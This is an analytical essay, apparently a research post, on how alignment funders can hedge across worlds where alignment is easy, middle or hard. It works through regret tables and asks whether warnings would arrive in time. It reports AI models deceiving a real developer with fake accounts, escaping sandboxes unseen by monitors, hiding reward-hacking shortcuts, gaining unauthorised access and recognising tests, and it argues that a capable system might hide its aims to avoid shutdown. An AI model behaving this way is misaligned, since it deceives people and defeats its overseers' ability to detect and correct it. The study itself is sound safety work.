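|---|---|---|---|---|---|
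| Extending present methods | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4.2 | 5 |
| Worst-case theory | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1.3 | 6 |
| A mixture of the two | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 2 |

Extending present methods has the highest expected value, at 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.2 points. The last column shows regret, which is how much worse a choice does in a given world than the best choice for that world. In the hard world, extending present methods removes no risk and theory removes 5 points, so the regret from extending present methods is 5. The mixture is never more than 2 points behind the best choice, so a funder who wants to keep its largest regret small should choose the mixture.

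But the mixture removes 0.7 percentage points less risk on average. If the catastrophe is extinction and there are 8 billion people, that means 56 million more expected deaths.

The comparison changes if the hard world is more likely. In this table, the middle world's probability stays at 0.3, so any probability added to the hard world comes from the easy world.

| Probability of the hard world | Extending present methods | Worst-case theory | Mixture |
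|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| 0.4 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

Extending present methods is the best choice until the probability of the hard world passes 0.34. The mixture is then best up to about 0.57, and theory is best above that. Two staff members at a foundation who put the probability at 0.05 and 0.30 therefore don't need to settle their disagreement, because both should extend present methods. Estimates of 0.30 and 0.40 would lead them to different choices.

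### Looking for the break points

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making, a method for finding break points like these. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, explains that the method uses computers to make better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts test a plan in very many possible futures, identify the conditions in which it does badly, and look for a plan that copes better or can adapt. Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues (2019), in a chapter also titled *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, apply the method to water planning, where past rainfall has become a poor guide to future supply.

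The method is meant for what RAND's 2012 review calls deep uncertainty, in which people don't know the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. In alignment, at least the right model and the probabilities are unknown. The review argues that hedging is worth more than the final refinements to a plan for the expected case.

A funder could begin with the scorecard's other assumptions:

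- **The middle world's probability.** The mixture overtakes present methods when the hard world's probability is above (2 − m)/5, where m is the probability of the middle world. As m rises from 0 to 0.5, the break point falls only from 0.40 to 0.30.
- **Harm in the hard world.** If extending present methods hides problems, as Martin warned it might, and so adds 2 points of risk in the hard world instead of having no effect, the break point falls from 0.34 to 0.24.
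- **What companies would do anyway.** If companies would achieve more than 70% of the easy-world benefit without the funder, the mixture leads even at the original probabilities.

Given these scores, the funder would learn little from refining its estimate of how likely the middle world is. It should instead find out what companies already plan to do and whether better ratings would conceal dangerous behaviour.

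### Should a funder minimise regret?

Choosing the programme whose maximum regret is smallest appeals to people who don't trust their probabilities. *How to think about an uncertain future*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that expected-value calculations work well for comparing well-studied health charities but are often the wrong tool for long-term problems.

However, minimising the maximum regret ignores probabilities even when people have good reason to believe them. Suppose the easy world has a probability of 0.89, the middle world 0.10 and the hard world 0.01. The mixture still has the lowest maximum regret, but it removes only 3.9 points of risk on average, compared with 5.7 for extending present methods.

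The choice can also depend on an option that the funder rejects. Suppose someone proposes a programme to inspect models' internal workings, which would remove 9 points of risk in the middle world and none in the others. The mixture is now 6 points behind the best choice in the middle world, and the new programme's largest regret is also 6. Extending present methods has a largest regret of 5, so it becomes the recommended choice, although neither it nor the mixture has changed. In practice, the funder would probably design a new mixture that included the inspection programme, but the example shows how easily someone could influence the result by adding a proposal.

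Another rule is to decide what result would be good enough and choose the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso call this robust satisficing in *What Makes A Good Decision?* (2011), and recommend it when uncertainty makes it unrealistic to look for the best outcome. If removing 3 points of risk is good enough, the mixture succeeds in all three worlds, present methods in two and theory in one. If the standard is 3.5 points, the mixture succeeds only in the easy world, and the rule favours present methods.

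*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) discusses two challenges to this rule. One is that it may rely on hidden probabilities, because counting the worlds in which a programme succeeds treats them as equally important. With a standard of 3.5 points, a funder could split the hard world into fast and slow versions with the same scores, and theory would then tie with present methods at two worlds each.

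The other challenge is whether anyone should settle for a good-enough result instead of seeking the best option with robustness taken into account. This challenge is especially hard to answer when the risk is extinction, because removing a fourth percentage point of risk saves as many lives on average as removing the third.

All of these rules depend on guesswork, because they use the same invented scores. The break points are more useful than either ranking, since the funder can see from them which guesses would change its decision. If its best estimate of the hard world's probability is 0.2 and it has no particular reason to doubt the scores, it should extend present methods. If it can't say whether the probability is 0.2 or 0.5, the mixture is a reasonable choice.

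### How funders say they choose

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025), assessors judge initial applications on whether the proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver. These are sensible criteria for a single project, but they don't cover how hard alignment would have to be for the project to matter. Two proposals could also both score well while depending on the same missing component.

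Applicants must address one of two broad problems described in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, or how to design systems that don't try. Funding both is a hedge, because the first kind of work is useful if the second fails. But the detailed research questions are organised by academic discipline, from the most theoretical to the most empirical, rather than by level of difficulty.

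UK AISI comes closest to stating a difficulty assumption when it says it funds this first kind of work because current alignment methods cannot ensure that systems act safely as they become more capable. This rules out the easy world but is consistent with both the middle and hard ones. The Alignment Project also allowed for other people's spending by choosing areas that it thinks other AI safety funders and researchers underrate.

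OpenAI says it contributed because outside research matters most if today's methods don't scale, which is a clearer statement about the difficulty of alignment. But it also says its grant did not influence the selection process, so this reasoning doesn't explain which projects received money.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) went further in 2025. Its *Request for Proposals* offered roughly $40 million for technical research and described two situations that shaped its choice of topics. In one, AI systems can do most office work at about a human level. In the other, they are far more capable than people, and most techniques that worked earlier may fail. Open Philanthropy was far from confident that any existing technique would work in the second situation, and thought the solution would probably require fundamental research.

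These are assumptions about difficulty as well as capability, but Open Philanthropy gave neither situation a probability and published no comparison of how each research area would perform in both. It listed 21 areas and marked eight as favourites, most of them experiments on current language models, such as testing whether a model can pretend to be aligned. It set a high bar for three areas, which were more transparent kinds of model, conceptual work on the risks, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence.

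A high bar for new approaches may be justified, because speculative proposals are hard to judge and a bad one can waste years of work, but it seems odd alongside a warning that none of the existing approaches may be enough. Open Philanthropy also admitted that its list favoured areas its evaluators knew well and was not an objective ranking. A scorecard would have shown whether the bar was high because the proposals had low expected benefits in the hard world or only because they were hard to judge.

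Since then, Coefficient Giving has put more effort into finding gaps and recruiting people to fill them. Its *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025) said that most activities that would improve the outcome of advanced AI probably had no significant project behind them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 post by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, says that staff identify a critical gap, recruit a founder and help the new project grow quickly. The grantmaker adds in the comments that a project can be worthwhile and still fall below the organisation's required return on investment.

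Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, launched in 2026, is a public search for such founders. Its suggested ideas come from grantmakers who have each endorsed a project and want to fund it, according to Coefficient Giving's *Build something important*. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* explains that junior staff on the technical safety team may write assessments of the importance, neglectedness and tractability of possible new projects.

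Looking for gaps resembles Davis's search for missing components, and could find cheap items that no existing organisation advocates for. But a gap matters most when filling it would let people complete an important task. Anyone assessing tractability also needs to state which world they are assuming. Extending present methods is highly tractable in the scorecard's easy world but achieves nothing in its hard one, so a single average would hide the difference.

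Coefficient Giving plans more explicitly for uncertainty about AI timelines than for uncertainty about how hard alignment will be. Most of its AI teams hedge across different timelines, and a separate team plans for transformative AI arriving within a few years. Its 2026 update describes no similar arrangement for difficulty, although its grant to Resolution supports research that would matter most if present methods fall short.

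Funders may discuss the difficulty of alignment in private, and their grants already cover several kinds of world. The easiest improvement would be to ask each applicant which worlds the project is meant to help in and what else would have to work for it to succeed. Grantmakers could then score the whole portfolio in each world and publish the break points, even if they kept their probabilities private.

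### Where the comparison with defence is weakest

Defence planners can study past wars, hold exercises and watch real opponents, whereas alignment researchers have to test their methods on models weaker than the ones that worry them most. Researchers do have some real incidents to study. Coefficient Giving mentions one in which OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such incidents are evidence about current systems, but a more capable system may fail differently.

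Researchers also have an advantage over military planners because they can build their own opponent. They can train a model to have hidden aims, copy it, run it thousands of times and examine its internal activity. Testing a detection method is therefore much cheaper than testing a war plan.

A more capable model may recognise the exercise as a test. Open Philanthropy lists this among the ways present safeguards could fail. Suppose a method detects 90% of current models with hidden aims. If a later model recognised half the tests and behaved perfectly in them, the method would detect it only 45% of the time. A score based on today's models is therefore least reliable for the hard world.

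In one respect, expected values are easier to defend in alignment than in war. Davis objected to weighting wars by their probability because cutting forces can make a war more likely. Alignment doesn't become harder because a funder stops preparing for it. But funding alignment research may speed up AI progress, if developers move faster because they think researchers have made AI safer.

The scorecard also assumes that partial progress reduces risk. The mixture scores 3 in the hard world because some theory is better than none. But if the theory is useless without one more component, such as a way to apply it in training, and the mixture doesn't fund that component, the mixture scores zero there. It would then do worse than extending present methods in the easy and middle worlds and no better in the hard one, so there would be no reason to choose it, however likely each world is.

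## Would evidence that alignment is hard arrive in time to act on it?

A funder who can't pay for every component of a solution now might plan to add the missing ones once evidence shows that alignment is hard. This plan relies on an option, and the option has value only if three conditions hold:

- the uncertainty resolves, because something happens that would settle how hard alignment is
- the funder can see it resolve
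- enough time remains to act

In the earlier example, where a £10 million programme and a perfect test were worth £35 million, all three conditions held. Suppose instead that the answer comes in time with probability q, and that otherwise nothing can be done. The funder gains £150 million if alignment is hard and the answer is in time, so the programme's value in millions of pounds is:

0.3 × 150 × q − 10 = 45q − 10

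The programme breaks even when q is about 22%, which is harder to reach than it seems because all three conditions must hold. If each has a 60% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, q is 0.6³, or just under 22%, and the programme loses a little money. If each has an 80% chance, q is 51% and the programme is worth £13 million.

The funder could also commit to both stages now. If the research would then finish in time, the value of committing doesn't depend on q.

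| Probability that alignment is hard | Value of committing now (£ million) | Value of waiting for the answer (£ million) | Waiting is better if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 45q − 10 | 22% |
| 0.4 | 20 | 60q − 10 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 75q − 10 | 67% |

Funders who are more worried about alignment therefore need a more reliable warning to justify waiting for it.

### Can anyone see how hard alignment is?

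Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that nobody has noticed. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that METR staff received later. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out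 misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe whether alignment is easy or hard. METR's agreement is therefore reassuring about the models of July 2026, but it is little evidence of how hard alignment is, and it becomes less reassuring as models become more capable.

The same problem affects any test that models would pass whether alignment is easy or hard. Suppose today's model has a 95% chance of passing a safety test if alignment is easy, and a 90% chance if alignment is hard but the problems appear only in more capable systems. A funder who begins with a 30% probability that alignment is hard should lower it only to 29% after a pass. If the model had a 30% chance of passing when alignment is hard, a pass would lower the probability to 12%.

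Passing a test is less informative when a model can recognise that it is being tested. METR (2026) warned in March that this awareness might weaken reassuring results about an earlier Anthropic model. A dispute over a later model, Claude Mythos 5, shows how hard the problem is to settle. The UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5, which had internet access and lacked its usual cyber safeguards, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations. The model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

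Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models knowing they were being tested. Better training would be a reason to think alignment is easier than it looked, but awareness of the test would not, and might mean alignment is harder.

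### Are the signs becoming harder to read?

Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, found that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. A Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives details of the experiments.

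Researchers gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can miss whatever the model works out without writing it down.

In another experiment, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can do. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated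 actions.

Google described a different way to lose a warning in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google noticed the mistake and gives it as a reason not to penalise written reasoning. Another developer could make the same mistake, see fewer admissions and conclude that alignment was going well.

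These experiments are better evidence about monitoring than about alignment. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything down may not be trying to hide its aims, and the institute told its models to attempt the escapes. But if a model had hidden aims, a funder would now be less likely to learn of them in time.

People can also miss evidence that they already have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real company's system in January. Anthropic found out in August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out the set that contained this case. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A funder waiting for this kind of evidence would have lost the seven months between the incident and its discovery.

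Some evidence has been easier to see. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews in May to forecast how oversight of AI would erode. By December, the institute's tests had confirmed much of the trend. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some properties were weakening "faster than we anticipated". Careful measurement can therefore reveal that a safeguard is failing before it fails completely.

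### How much time is left?

Faster AI progress brings the deadline closer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

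Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders can't check the whole case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

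Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) explains that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company seemed less sure a month later, when Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

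Both reports could be accurate, because the companies use different measures and may be progressing at different speeds. The faster company matters more to a funder, because the first dangerous deployment by any company ends the option.

Suppose a funder expected dangerous systems to arrive in four years if progress continued at the old pace, and a large alignment programme would take three years. The table applies METR's range of estimates to the four-year deadline.

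| Speed of AI progress compared with the old pace | Years until dangerous systems | Years to spare |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| 1.4 | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| 1.9 | 2.1 | −0.9 |
| 2.9 | 1.4 | −1.6 |

Even at the 1.4 estimate, the programme would be slightly late. At 1.9, the funder would have had to expand it almost a year ago. The table also assumes that the speed stays constant, but progress could keep accelerating as better models help build their successors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent this, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If well-informed forecasters can be that wrong within a year, a funder should not plan to use the last few months before its estimated deadline.

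News about the pace of progress may have come late. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version of its report, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic acknowledged in its amended S-1 securities filing (2026) that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. If the July models had already crossed the threshold, the public waited almost four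 months for that news, even though Anthropic was measuring the speed-up itself.

### How fast can alignment research expand?

Suppose the three-year programme consists of a year to train people, a year of steps that depend on one another, and a year of work that several teams can share.

| What the funder can obtain | Years needed |
|---|---|
| The original team | 3.0 |
| Twice as many people | 2.5 |
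| Unlimited people | 2.0 |
| AI that makes only the shared work ten times faster | 2.1 |
| AI that makes the shared work and the dependent steps ten times faster | 1.2 |

Adding people speeds up only the work they can divide among themselves. AI assistance could do much more if it also sped up the steps that have to happen in order. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that this is already happening at Anthropic. (She works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.) In her view, the effect is more like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day than like giving each one a team of ten.

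Cotra's estimate of a tenfold effect comes from a simple model. AI progress depends on computing power as well as better methods, so doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If these are equally important and computing power grows no faster than before, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because ideas become harder to find. She calls the result very uncertain, though Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

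Under the same model, if AI made alignment researchers work ten times as fast but they had no more computing power, they would get results √10, or about 3.2, times as fast. Mathematical theory might speed up more because it needs fewer large experiments. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and developing a theory of how AI systems generalise is not one of them, because nobody has an answer to check it against. A misaligned AI system might also do the work badly on purpose, and this risk is greatest if alignment is hard, which is when the funder most needs the help.

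AI assistance therefore doesn't guarantee that a programme started late will finish in time. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the 1.2-year programme would finish with almost a year to spare, but the 2.5-year programme would be about five months late. A funder could improve its chances by paying now for the year of training, which AI shortens least in this example, and by testing which alignment tasks AI does well.

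### Would anyone act on the evidence?

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 after problems at the company or in its training. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some training for two weeks. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

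The UK AI Security Institute also paused its riskiest cyber tests after the Mythos 5 incident. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it introduced tighter controls on internet access and real-time monitoring, and resumed most testing by 1 October.

These pauses are good evidence that an organisation can stop quickly after a clear failure. But each followed an incident with a practical remedy, and none lasted long enough to train a new research team. Evidence that alignment is hard might call for a pause of years with no known remedy, while competitors carried on. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) says that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a critic accused Anthropic of abandoning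 its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. That flexibility may help a company respond to surprises, but it gives a funder less reason to count on a pause.

Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI think the evidence already justifies stopping training. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported on 24 November that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

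Employees have seen models that outsiders have not. If their fears are correct, people inside the companies are beginning to learn how hard alignment is from evidence that a foundation can't see. But their fears don't prove that alignment is hard, and the report does not establish how many people share them.

People can also disagree about what a warning means. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, discusses a public resignation from Anthropic and an estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, that AI has a more than 10% chance of causing human extinction within a decade. But Franzen remains more worried about people using AI to hurt one another. If a funder waits for everyone to agree that alignment is hard, the option may expire first.

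### Gradual warnings or sudden failure?

People who expect early warnings argue that companies release AI systems in steps and that weaker systems make mistakes before stronger ones can do irreversible damage. The incidents of 2026 support this view. Mythos 5 deceived a real developer but did not cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic and the institute were able to study what it had done. The institute then changed its tests. If misaligned systems usually fail clumsily at first, society will get many such warnings, and a funder can expand its programme after an early one.

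The opposing argument is that a system capable of a decisive failure would have reasons to avoid a small one. If it understood that people would retrain it or shut it down for misbehaving, it could behave well until they could no longer stop it. Developers might unintentionally help by correcting the failures they see, which removes the clumsy systems and leaves any that hide their aims. The run at Google is a mild example, because training against visible shortcuts left more hidden ones. A sudden failure could also happen without a plan. Anthropic's report lists among its limitations that dangerous capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

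The disagreement depends on whether weak systems fail in similar ways to strong ones. Suppose each generation of models before a dangerous one has a 30% chance of producing an unmistakable warning early enough to act on.

| Situation | Chance of at least one warning | Value of the programme (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Five generations, with independent chances | 83% | 27 |
| Two generations, with independent chances | 51% | 13 |
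| Any number of generations, if what hides one problem hides them all | 30% | 3.5 |

The world could move from the first row to the second if progress speeds up and each generation is a bigger step than the last. It could also move there if companies keep their strongest models internal, because outsiders would see fewer generations. Measurement may also fail to keep up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

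The evidence from 2026 makes it difficult to believe that there would be no warning if alignment were hard. There is less support for the idea that the warning would be unmistakable. Deception, sandbox escapes and hidden shortcuts have all occurred, but one would expect them both if alignment were hard and in a middle world where better supervision is enough. A funder waiting for proof that alignment is hard could see several more such incidents without getting it.

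### Paying for information and the authority to use it

A funder can also try to raise q. In the original example, each extra percentage point of q is worth £450,000, so better evidence can be worth paying for. But evidence is useful only if someone acts on it. The next table therefore separates the chance that the funder sees the evidence in time from the chance that the funder then expands its programme and developers wait for the results.

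| Seen in time | Acted on | q | Value of the programme (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 1 |
| 80% | 50% | 40% | 8 |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 8 |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 19 |

Either improvement alone adds about £7 million. Together they add almost £18 million, which is more than the sum of the two because better evidence is worth more to people who can act on it.

Outside evaluators have recently gained more information. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team has. Anthropic cannot veto METR's risk analysis, but it can redact confidential details.

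In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No", arguing that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the officials who supervise banks from the inside, but a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Gyges is right that METR can't stop a release. METR's work may still have some influence, since Anthropic acknowledged meeting its threshold five days after METR published its estimate. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the estimate led to the acknowledgement.

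A foundation can't give evaluators legal authority, but it can pay for work on how a regulator might use their findings. It fully controls its own money, so it could agree in advance what evidence would trigger an expansion of its funding and who would decide. One trigger might be a model that passes every test for hidden aims and later turns out to have had them. The board then wouldn't have to start debating what counts as evidence when the evidence arrives.

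The foundation could also set a deadline and expand the programme if the answer has not come by then. At a 0.3 probability of the hard world, expanding without an answer gains £10 million on average, before subtracting the £10 million already spent. If the deadline is the last date that leaves enough time to finish the research, the programme is worth 45q + 10(1 − q) − 10 = 35q. At a q of 25%, that is almost £9 million, compared with about £1 million without the deadline.

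This rule assumes that the lack of an answer is not evidence that alignment is easy. It also suits only funders who already think there is a substantial probability that alignment is hard. A foundation that puts that probability at 0.1 would expect to lose £30 million by expanding without an answer, so it should close the programme if the date passes without one.
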